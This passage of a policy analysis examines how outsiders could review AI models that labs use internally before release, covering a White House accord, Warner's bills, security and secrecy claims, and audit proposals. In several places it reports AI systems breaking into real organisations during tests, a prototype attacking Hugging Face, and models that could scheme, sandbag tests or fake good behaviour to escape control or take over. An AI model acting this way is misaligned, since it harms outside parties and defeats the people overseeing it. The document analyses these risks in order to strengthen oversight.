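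The wider reading is more natural. OpenAI, a signatory, treats internal deployment as a stage in a model's life, and the accord's wording about unintended access to technical systems is clearly a response to what happened in company tests. Even on the narrow reading, "training" would cover the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was training it with reinforcement learning in May and June. The accord therefore applies much earlier than a test before release would.

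But the auditor's task is to assess controls, not to examine a model. An auditor could do this by reading monitoring policies, sampling alerts and interviewing staff, without ever prompting the newest internal model. That would be a document review, with the limits METR faced in October. The December announcement describes the auditor's job more broadly, as to "monitor model safety", and a company that took this phrase seriously would have to give the auditor some access to the models. Neither description gives the auditor a right to query them.

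Each company chooses its own auditor. Desai notes that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A shared body could eventually set such rules. The accord requires the companies to meet regularly to agree on standards, and leading developers have separately proposed a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

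The findings go to the board committee. Neither Mascellino's account of the accord nor the December deadlines include a duty to publish them or send them to the government. A company could complete all four layers while the public learned only that an audit had taken place. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were not binding, but anyone could read that METR found the argument inadequate. A board committee can tell executives to fix a fault, which METR could not, but it can do so without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

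### Warner's two bills

Warner introduced two versions of his proposal within about two months. The earlier one, the Secure AI Act, was part of a package he unveiled on 21 July. King & Spalding call it the first proposed federal mandate for access to frontier models before release. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access at least 21 days before "introducing a model into interstate or foreign commerce". It would have to hand over the weights and the configuration files and software needed to run the model.

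Having the weights would give the NSA stronger access than any METR obtained in its pilot. The agency could run a model on its own machines, without the company's filters, and test it for as long as it liked. It would also create a second copy of the weights that could be stolen.

The NSA could not use this access to stop a release. Its director would share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions", and the company could release the model even if the agency had not finished testing. After a warning and seven days to comply, a developer that still refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. Over a year, that minimum comes to $36.5 million, which a company with tens of billions in revenue could afford. The existing arrangement under Executive Order 14409, from June, is weaker still because companies may decline the government's invitation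 to provide models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before a planned release.

Cruz blocked the later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would require access at least 45 days before release and set deadlines for reporting incidents. Warner introduced it with Brian Schatz of Hawaii on 24 September. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner had little hope that day: "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing."

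Five days later, Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. His objection is little evidence of how the other 98 senators would have voted. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, but expected Congress to be away until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

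Cruz was working on his own bill, which may have given him a reason to block Warner's. Semafor reported that he was drafting it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and that it was the only AI safety bill thought to have a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". That description leaves out the dangers most specific to internal use, which are sabotage of a company's own research and agents that escape from tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan talks had stalled by the day Cruz objected to Warner's bill.

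### Whether the bills reach a model that is never released

The accord and the bill very probably don't cover models used only inside the company. If a company never plans to release a model, there is no date from which to count back 45 days. Under the July bill, the duty arises when a developer introduces the model itself into commerce, and the fine runs only while the model remains available. A company that uses a model to write its products is engaged in commerce, but it would have a strong argument that use by its own staff neither introduces the model into commerce nor makes it available. The bill's proposed public registry has the same gap, because developers would have to register a model only before introducing it into commerce.

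For models that do reach customers, a long access window can cover the whole period of internal use if release comes quickly. Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos on 24 February, and the company announced its limited release on 7 April. If that announcement had counted as the release, a 21-day rule would have required access by 17 March, after three weeks of internal use. A 45-day rule would have required it by 21 February, three days before most staff could use the model. (Some partners had Mythos before the announcement, so both deadlines might have been earlier.) The 45-day rule would not have given anyone access to OpenAI's prototype.

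### The case against delaying release

A rule that makes release slower or more expensive but doesn't apply to internal use gives a company a reason to keep a model in-house for longer. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that this could make the worst outcomes more likely. Its author worries most about a misaligned AI taking control and about a small group using AI to take control.

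In this argument, a company first uses a model internally for AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor, which the company then releases. If the successor is able to take over and has goals that lead it to, the catastrophe happens after release, but a safety check at release may come too late. The internal model did much to determine the successor's goals, so the decisive mistake may be months old by the time a government tests the successor. A model capable of taking over might also fake good behaviour in the tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back.

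While a model's release is delayed, independent researchers can't study it, and officials and the public form their views of AI from weaker systems. The essay holds that a restricted release, like the one Anthropic gave Mythos, misses most of the benefits of a broad one.

Outside reviewers lose evidence too, since METR relied partly on months of uneventful public use when it reviewed the case for Opus 4.6.

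Suppose a company would normally release a model after 42 days of internal use, but a new law requires it to submit the finished version for 45 days of tests first. If the tests start only when the model is ready for sale, the internal-only period grows from 42 days to 87, and staff can use the model for research throughout. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview in about four months, so an extra six weeks is a large part of the time between one model and the next.

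The author tentatively advises against delaying release unless companies also slow development and internal use, but sees several arguments for delay. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, because fewer people can ask the model for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Early release also lets rivals use the model for their own AI research or train on its outputs, which the author thinks is plausibly its biggest drawback. And a habit of delaying release might lead companies to delay internal use later.

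The weakest part is the treatment of Mythos. The author would have released it soon after training, on the grounds that it did not pose a significant risk of *global* catastrophe. That is a very high bar for delaying a release. A model that can find tens of thousands of software flaws could help criminals shut down hospitals without threatening civilisation, and giving the people who maintain the software a few months' head start has some value.

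### Starting the clock at internal use

The best reply to the essay's objection is that giving an outside tester access need not delay release. The tester can work while staff are using the model and the company is preparing to sell it, so a 45-day window adds time only if the company would otherwise have released the model sooner or hands it over late. The objection therefore has little force against a rule that requires access, though it does apply to rules that hold a model back.

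Such a rule could take effect when staff start using a model for real work, whatever the company's plans for it. It would have given outsiders access to Mythos from 24 February and to OpenAI's prototype before July. A company could no longer postpone scrutiny by keeping a model in-house, and it could release the model whenever it was ready. Advocacy groups had asked Senate leaders for something similar in mid-September, calling for mandatory independent evaluations before models are deployed "both internally and externally".

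If an assessor must finish testing a model, or approve it, before staff can use it, the company's research has to wait. Companies would resist that much more than a visit from a tester. This requirement might still be right for models that could do most AI research by themselves. In a footnote, the essay goes further and suggests that companies should release such models before using them for their own AI research. This would end the period of internal-only use for the models where it matters most, but it would also give criminals and competitors access to a very capable model on the first day. Developers and governments seem unlikely to agree to it.

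A trigger based on internal use is also harder to define than one based on release. A product launch is public, but a company may give a new version to three people on Monday and three hundred by Friday, then train it further the week after. The trigger could be based on Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks or on the number of staff with access. The government would still have to learn that the model exists, and under both of Warner's bills it would first hear from the developer when a release was coming. Moving the July bill's registration duty from first sale to first internal use would be a small change to the text. The registry would have to be confidential at that stage, or competitors could see what each company had in training.

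## Whether security or commercial secrecy explains the lack of access

In the United States, a developer can decide for itself whether outsiders see an internal-only model. Companies that withhold access usually cite security or the protection of trade secrets. Another possible explanation is that nobody requires them to grant access and granting it takes work. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same decision, but it matters which is usually decisive, because a company worried about theft might admit an assessor who follows the same security rules as its own staff, whereas a company worried about competitors might not.

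### The case for security

A thief has more to gain from an internal-only model than from one on sale. An essay in AI Frontiers points out that a foreign government that wants to match the leading developers, rather than trail them by some months, would have to steal their models before release. The theft would also spare it a training run, which by 2025 cost close to $1 billion. Each additional person with access to the model gives a spy another person to bribe, deceive or hack.

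Security lapses have exposed AI companies' research and models. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, so people with official credentials can also be careless.

The most thorough list of what could go wrong comes from Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with funding from Google, after workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. They name seven risks:

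- theft of the model;
- theft of enough knowledge about its training to build a similar one;
- tampering with the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen passwords or keys;
- access that stays open after the assessor's work has ended.

Even query access carries some risk, because someone who collects enough of a model's outputs can train an imitation on them. An assessor who can read or change the weights could do much more damage. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of these threats are hypothetical, and their examples mostly come from ordinary business software and criminal misuse, not from outside evaluations.

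Security is also a good reason to keep dangerous methods secret. Nobody can make an attack on widely used cryptography secret again once it has leaked, so Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the attacks their models found.

### The case for commercial secrecy

An assessor who studies an internal model thoroughly will learn information valuable to rivals, such as when the next model is due, how the company trained it and how much computing power it took. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on computing power can reveal a company's research strategy, or a new training run well before release. If the figures showed a big shift towards internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. A company whose model can speed up its research, and whose competitors have no such model, has an obvious reason to keep its use of the model secret.

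Avoiding embarrassment is a related motive. In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch listed the likely leaks from early access as product details, capabilities and demonstrations of models misbehaving. A confidentiality agreement can protect the first two fairly well, but it is less effective against embarrassment, because the assessor or regulator who reads the confidential file may be the person the company least wants to alarm. Charnock and colleagues concede that private disclosure can't remove this risk. They also warn that pressure to publish might discourage companies from examining their own practices closely.

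METR's security rules hint at what AI companies most want to protect. METR (2026) sorts the data it holds into four levels of sensitivity. Access to non-public models and hidden chains of thought is at the third level. The fourth and most sensitive level covers business information, such as model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. The ranking is METR's own, but because METR depends on developers' trust, it presumably reflects their priorities.

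### No duty, little time and few assessors

Often, a company may never have considered letting outsiders in, though both explanations assume that it did and decided against it. Outside tests are tied to release, so nobody has a reason to schedule one for a model with no release date. Even Anthropic's own staff had not run the company's full set of pre-release tests on "Model 2", the internal-only model in its August risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

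Access also takes staff time. Anthropic said its early work with METR needed "significant science and engineering support". The blog AI Lab Watch quotes this remark with some scepticism, accepting that deep access might be hard to arrange but not seeing why letting an evaluator send prompts should be. Document review takes staff time too. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff answered more than two dozen questions about particular passages. Few organisations can do this work, and requests tend to go to the same ones.

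Access can depend heavily on one employee. David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic on a project that, according to METR, an Anthropic employee started separately from METR's assessment of the four companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI did not have a similar visit, but nothing published suggests that any of them refused one.

### What each explanation predicts

If companies refuse access for security reasons, the limits should depend on who the reviewer is and where they do the work. A reviewer who has passed background checks and uses a company laptop in the company's offices is about as likely to leak something as an employee with the same permissions. That reviewer should see nearly everything except the model weights and working attack methods, which most employees shouldn't have either.

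If commercial secrecy explains the limits on access, they should remain even for that same reviewer, and they should apply to methods, quantities and dates. A reviewer may later work for or advise a competitor, and security measures don't stop people from using what they remember.

If outsiders lack access mostly because companies have no duty to grant it, we should expect few outright refusals. Companies would limit the time, the scope and the number of models, and would loosen those limits when somebody asked for more or when a scandal made openness useful to them.

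The table compares what the public could read with what the assessors saw for the main items from the earlier cases. This comparison is more informative than redactions from published reports, which are a poor test of these predictions because publication informs both spies and rivals. The table marks the motive as inferred where the company gave no clear reason.

| What the company withheld | From whom | Stated reason | Does the reason hold against a vetted reviewer on site? |
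|---|---|---|---|
| Details of data filtering and of differences between models (Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025) | The public | Preventing misuse; commercial sensitivity | No. METR read the full text |
| Five passages of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (2026) | The public | Intellectual property for four, public safety for one | No. METR read all five |
| Internal tests and monitoring data behind the February 2026 report on automated research | The public, and METR in part | None given. Inferred: a mixture of secrecy and convenience | No reason to test |
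| An incident that bears on alignment (August 2026 risk report) | The public | Unclear. Inferred: fear of helping someone evade safeguards | Probably not |
| The most informative evidence on research speed (Anthropic, autumn 2026) | The public | It could help competitors develop AI faster | No. METR's team saw it |
| Most extracts from agents' raw reasoning, and the agents' budgets (OpenAI, August 2026) | The public | Intellectual property | No. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts |
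| Use of the prototype that attacked Hugging Face | The investigators | OpenAI had barred its own researchers too | Partly. Running the model is risky whoever asks, but a sealed-off test might have been possible |
| Training records of that prototype from May and June | The investigators | Outside the agreed scope. Inferred: lack of time, trade secrets or embarrassment | No security reason given |
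| New attacks on cryptography, and the names of the algorithms | The public, and probably most assessors | Security | Yes for the methods, much less so for questions about the model |

Anthropic showed METR most of what it kept from the public, including the evidence on research speed, which is highly commercially sensitive. At Anthropic, then, commercial secrecy seems to restrict what assessors may publish more than what they may see.

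Five passages in the report on Opus 4.6 were withheld from the public, also mostly for commercial reasons. Four were marked as intellectual property. METR agreed with that label for most of them, but found that one contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. It would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security". METR thought publishing the five would have done Anthropic some harm and told the public little about the risk, although part of one passage could have been published with little harm.

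Marked redactions account for only part of what readers cannot see. The February report on automated research had no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not read. METR (2026) did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Anthropic also removed an incident from the August report. In its critique of that report, Claude ranked the incident among the most informative about alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

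OpenAI's investigation fits the security explanation poorly. The three investigators worked on site and had read many raw chains of thought, so OpenAI evidently trusted them with sensitive material. Yet the prototype's training records and the company's safeguards stayed out of scope. Commercial secrecy would explain excluding the training records, which would reveal methods, and a review of the safeguards might have been embarrassing. But OpenAI also supplied far more transcripts when the investigators asked, and turned down one broader request because of the time it would take, as one would expect of a company with no duty to do more. The published evidence isn't enough to tell these motives apart.

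Two other episodes count against security as the general explanation. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have let British and American government testers attack non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Practice against those filters would be very useful to an attacker. Anthropic also declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, test Mythos 5.1 before release, even though the institute had already tested an earlier Mythos. Doubts about the institute's security are therefore an unlikely reason, though this too is an inference.

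Fear of embarrassment explains less of the lack of access than one might expect, at least at Anthropic. The company let METR report publicly that one of its tests for covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that an automated scan of its training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them.

Usually no outsider sees an internal model at all, and the best explanation is that companies have no duty to allow it. Fear of theft is probably not the main reason, since four large developers gave METR query access to their best internal models within a month of each other. Security does justify withholding a few things, mainly weights and attack methods, even from people on site. But security and commercial secrecy can overlap. A company's training methods are valuable to both a rival and a hostile state, so a company that redacts them can accurately cite either "intellectual property" or "security".

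### The arrest and the Cathedral intrusion

Two events in October 2026 strengthened the general argument for caution. On 9 October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a week after the company found a recording device hidden in a conference room. Prosecutors accuse him of planting it to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology. According to Associated Press' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026), OpenAI said the device was sophisticated, encrypted and designed to evade detection, and that the company had evidence he planned to place more. OpenAI fired him and reported no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors don't explain in the complaint what he wanted the recordings for.

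If the accusation is true, the person who got furthest was someone OpenAI had screened, hired and given a badge. An outside assessor with a badge could do the same thing, so the case supports background checks and limits on where assessors can go. But a handful of assessors adds little to the risk that every employee already poses. The alleged target was talk about technology, which a company would want to protect from both spies and competitors.

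In the second event, Cathedral, a startup that former DOGE staff founded to sell AI security tools, used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. It was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through suppliers' software. Cathedral reached meeting notes, salary and job-offer details, and internal chat messages about advanced AI models. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) gives a more detailed account, based on the Washington Post's reporting.

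Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral did not reach model weights, the code of Anthropic's AI systems, or customers' conversations with its models. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

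Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what the intrusion means. Cathedral saw a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it did. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, connected outside software is a risk for every company, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

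The intrusion confirms that attackers can get in through a connection to an outside organisation. It also shows that Anthropic had accepted this risk to use ordinary sales and office software. A company that does so can't consistently treat outside connections as a sufficient reason to exclude assessors. An assessor's connection does lead to more sensitive things than a sales tool's does, but that is a reason to have the assessor work on the company's own systems.

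### Leaks and near-misses at outside assessors

As of early December 2026, no public report traces the theft of an internal-only model's weights, or of a dangerous method, to an independent safety assessor, though there are several near-misses and related cases.

In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure, caused partly by inadequate protection. It is the clearest case of approved outsiders' access ending in a leak. But Meta had given out copies of the weights, which did not happen in METR's pilot or at OpenAI in August, and query access would not have allowed the same leak.

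METR had security failures of its own in 2026, though as far as it knows they did not expose any secrets. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive data put an AI-written app on a personal server, and a flaw silently disabled the app's login check. An attacker found the app, got an agent to reveal a key to public models, and used about $600,000 worth of computing credit over three weeks. METR didn't notice because it was used to heavy traffic from its own tests.

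The incident in May came closer to the kind of leak developers fear. METR had accidentally put some sensitive data from AI models in a database meant for harmless material, and a bug in a public web page made that data accessible. The attackers, who may have been after access to frontier models, probed the page in passing. METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug, which an independent researcher reported. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public website from its internal systems.

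In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Tom's Hardware traces this to a chain of supplier breaches that began with LiteLLM, a software tool, and continued with Mercor, which handles data for AI developers. According to some reports, the users exploited shared accounts and keys belonging to security-testing contractors. If so, the contractors were outside testers in a broad sense, though they were not assessing the model's safety for the public. The users could run the model, but there is no evidence that they obtained its weights.

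An outside assessor's carelessness can evidently endanger strangers as well as the developer. Three of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in the test environment of the security company Irregular, where a mistake had left machines connected to the internet. The models were told that they were in a simulation and instructed to find information hidden on another machine, but they broke into real organisations instead. Two of the three organisations had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that nothing leaked from Anthropic because the tests ran separately from its internal systems and customer data. One of the models was an internal research model, so Anthropic had been willing to let such a model run in an outside partner's environment.

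This record doesn't establish that deep access is safe, because few outsiders have had it and both assessors and companies have reasons not to disclose leaks. But a company that refuses access on the grounds that assessors leak can point mainly to a three-year-old case in which the developer gave away the weights. The better-documented losses of 2026 came through employees and suppliers.

### What assessors do not ask for

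Assessors need companies more than companies need them. METR relies on developers for permission and for free computing credit, including the credit that the attacker used up in March. If METR and a company fell out, the company would lose some credibility and METR would lose part of its work.

METR has openly described how its need for good relations with the companies affected its pilot assessment. That need was one reason it let companies withdraw without any public record. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to the risk, so interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR stands by its conclusions.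 One reader commented that the evaluator is the more dependent party in the relationship.

Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is standard good practice. Readers lose more when comparisons are left out, because they may well want to know which company has the weakest safeguards, and METR was the only outsider that had examined all four.

Assessors' dependence on AI companies also affects what they say outside their reports. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping remarks about a company's abilities except in official communications. New employees practise answering awkward questions. An organisation that holds other people's secrets needs such rules, because even admitting that it has no access to a model can reveal something. But they also mean that the best-informed outsiders seldom criticise a company in public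 beyond what their formal reports contain. Before publishing its account of the attacks on its own systems, METR showed the text to several of the companies it works with and made small changes to the wording.

Assessors still push back. METR, for example, has been blunt in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. But some METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, which gives them access to more information and so more to lose if the arrangement ends.

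This dependence makes it harder to tell why companies withhold things. If an assessor doesn't ask for training records or release dates because the request might annoy the company, there is no refusal on record and the company never has to give a reason. The known cases of withholding are therefore probably incomplete, and the missing ones likely involve whatever assessors thought companies would most dislike handing over.

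## What proposals for outside oversight of internal deployment require

An assessor who depends on a company's goodwill has to decide which requests are worth making. Written rules could remove that problem by setting in advance when outsiders are told about a model in internal use, what they may examine, and who can act on the findings. Existing laws do only part of this. California and New York require summaries of risk from internal use but don't specify what the summaries must contain.

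Four proposals go further and are detailed enough to compare. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) asks companies to make a formal decision before staff may use a new model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues) sets a standard for reports on the risks of internal use. Charnock and colleagues list the facts that companies should disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to check companies' claims.

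| | *AI Behind Closed Doors* | Delaney and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A plan to let staff use a new model | A system riskier than any the developer has released, or a change that undermines the last safety case | A significant change in internal use | A regular schedule, plus events such as training runs, releases and incidents |
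| Evidence or access | Tests for scheming and of safeguards; rules on who may use the model | A safety case covering misbehaving models and malicious insiders | Answers on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance | From query access and a few documents up to every model and record |
| Recipients | An oversight board, staff with access, selected government agencies | Regulators; the public gets a summary | Regulators and trusted assessors; the public gets a summary | The company's board and executives, sometimes regulators; the public gets a summary |
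| Frequency | Before each new system, then continuing oversight | Within 14 days of a relevant change, and at least quarterly | On a significant change, and at least every 90 days | Yearly or half-yearly for governance, continuous for fast-changing systems |
| Protection of secrets | Confidentiality agreements, secure rooms, cleared staff | Redaction and a confidential annex | General public summaries, private detail, short delays | On-site work, monitored devices, legal liability |
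| If the finding is bad | The board can refuse or restrict use; an agency might veto it | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic | Recommendations; certification can lapse |

### A decision before staff get access

Stix and colleagues propose dividing responsibility for internal deployment between two groups. A team of the company's own technical and governance staff tests the model and sets up access controls. A separate board reads the team's report, can ask for more tests, and decides which staff, if any, may use the model and for what. The board could consist of independent experts whom the company appoints, or of government officials once models become a national security concern.

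The tests focus on scheming, because a model that hides its goals might deliberately underperform in every other test, including tests of whether it can help with biological weapons. Control evaluations then check whether the company's safeguards would hold if a scheming model had gone undetected. Outside specialists should take part, with access to the chain of thought, permission to fine-tune the model (train it further), and enough time. If the board approves the model, it writes a usage policy, which might, for example, cap the share of critical code that the model may write on its own.

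Staff and selected government agencies should have a system card for the model by the time staff start using it. Agencies might also get a safety case, so that they and the company can write an emergency plan in advance. In return, a government could offer the company help with security or energy supplies.

The appendix to *AI Behind Closed Doors* answers the objection that governments should not inspect products that are not for sale. In the United States, a manufacturer needs a special certificate before it can test-fly a new type of aircraft, and must keep the flights within a designated area. A test reactor that will never supply the grid still needs a construction permit and an operating licence. These are good precedents for oversight before sale, but these rules work partly because regulators know what to check. An applicant for a reactor permit must meet listed design criteria, but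 there is no agreed test for whether an AI model is scheming.

The board is the weakest part of the plan, because a company that appoints a board can usually replace it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this and cite what happened to decisions by OpenAI's previous board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 before he returned. Government officials would be harder to remove, but they can take part only if the company invites them or a law requires it.

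### What a report should contain

Delaney and colleagues organise their standard around two dangers: a model misbehaving on its own, and an employee or contractor misusing, stealing or altering a model. For each, the company must discuss means, motive and opportunity, the categories METR used in its 2026 pilot. Evidence on a model's opportunity includes how much of its code goes into production without human review, whether it can expand its own permissions, what fraction of known bad behaviour the company's AI monitors catch, and how often they raise false alarms. On insiders, the company would report how many people have each kind of access, including to versions with fewer safeguards and to the weights of retired models.

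Several of the requirements would have prevented faults that METR found in Anthropic's reports. A company has to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain why it left out any listed type of evidence. If it surveys staff about how much AI speeds up their work, it should consider how the questions are worded, who is asked and how long each person spent on a question.

Under the standard, a company has to argue that internal use is not meaningfully more dangerous than AI systems and other tools that are already publicly available. This makes sense for an employee who wants help with a weapon and could use a public model instead. It is harder to apply to sabotage, because a public chatbot has no access to the company's training code, though Delaney and colleagues do count wider access as part of the added risk. The permitted level of risk also rises whenever any developer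 releases a more dangerous model. Charnock and colleagues have a similar worry, that companies might defend poor internal controls by pointing to competitors whose controls are worse.

The disclosure table by Charnock and colleagues is shorter and more concrete. It has four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models relate to the company's public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the computing power for running models internally goes to them.
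- **Usage:** which tasks they do, how long they typically work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors the models, whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors, and how they score on tests of misalignment.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and how it reviews its own rules.

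The proposal singles out four questions for companies that find its full requirements too demanding. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how would it respond? How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models? What safety mitigations does it have? What share of changes to the training pipeline do human experts review?

Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal models a company has in use and for how long, but gave these questions lower priority. That seems a mistake. Companies could report the date on which staff started using a model with almost no effort, and without it outsiders can't tell how long the model had been in use before they tested it.

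Each report would have a public version and a confidential one. The public version might say that models help to write training code, while the confidential one would tell a regulator or an assessor such as METR which parts of the pipeline the models can change and who approves the changes. For now, Charnock and colleagues let each company decide which details to keep confidential.

#### Racing and cost

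Disclosure could encourage competitors to race, for example by showing that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal models. Stix and colleagues would therefore tell the public only about general procedures, such as whether an oversight board exists and who sits on it. Charnock and colleagues would publish more, but would restrict figures about computing power to a confidential report if even a summary might prompt rivals to race.

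The objection that disclosure could fuel a race between AI companies is strongest for news of a sudden jump in ability, which the answer to one of the four priority questions would reveal. It is weak for the share of training code that humans review and the list of forbidden uses, because this information would do little to help a rival catch up. Companies also announce their own advances when doing so benefits them, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did with its figures on research automation. Fear of a race may justify withholding some answers from the public, but it is a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator.

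Charnock and colleagues did not study how much work these reports would take, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models. A company that needs months to do this probably isn't keeping track of its models, which is a more serious problem than the reporting work. Delaney and colleagues limit the work by letting a company cite recent tests instead of repeating them, report only on its riskiest internal system, and largely reaffirm its last report if little has changed.

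### Checking what companies report

A company could follow either reporting scheme and still be wrong or dishonest about its models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims using non-public information, and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They define four "AI Assurance Levels" and give their own rough estimates of the costs.

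| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, chains of thought, some documents and interviews | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | Training and testing logs, computing records, unredacted safety documents, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
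| 3 | Several years | All models, including their weights; all relevant decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

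In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended Level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought Level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and Level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

A Level 1 audit provides little scrutiny of internal models. The auditor examines one system, typically over a few weeks, and largely takes the company's word about the rest. The auditor can therefore conclude that the flagship product is under control but miss a riskier model inside the company, an error Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness." Scrutinizing internal deployment requires at least Level 2. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first Level 1 audits. METR's autumn 2026 work at Anthropic, which took 11 weeks and drew on interviews and computing data,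 looks closer to Level 2, although it addressed a single question.

Cost is a weak objection to this scheme, because a $1 million audit would cost about a thousandth as much as a $1 billion training run. Qualified people are much scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms work with specialist AI assessors, and that academics, including graduate students, train as part-time auditors. They also point out that if only some companies pay for audits, the careful companies bear a cost that their least careful competitors avoid.

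#### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to own shares in the company they audit, separate audits from consulting, require a waiting period for people moving between companies and auditors, and forbid payment that depends on the result. They don't think this is enough, because the auditor may still hope for future work. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the audited company. They also propose a body to inspect and discipline auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI models, so they are partly proposing rules for their own field.

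An audit can be honest and still examine the wrong things. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The warning applies directly to the White House accord, under which each company picks its own auditor and the auditor need not examine any model.

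Employees could do part of the work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that reports directly to the board of directors and in principle has unrestricted access to the company's information. Such a department could examine a model on its first day of use, with less risk of leaks than an outside firm. It could also carry out audits more often than once a year, which matters because, by a figure the paper cites, major models appear about every 110 days. But Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to give credible assurance by themselves. Internal auditors may contribute most to outside scrutiny by keeping good records for an external auditor to check later.

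### One model under all four proposals

Suppose a company gives staff its most capable model on day 0. On day 40, further training makes the model much better at AI research, and the company lets it change training code without a person approving each change. On day 100, the company releases the model or decides to keep it in-house.

| | Day 0: staff start using the model | Day 40: upgrade | Day 100: released or kept in-house |
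|---|---|---|---|
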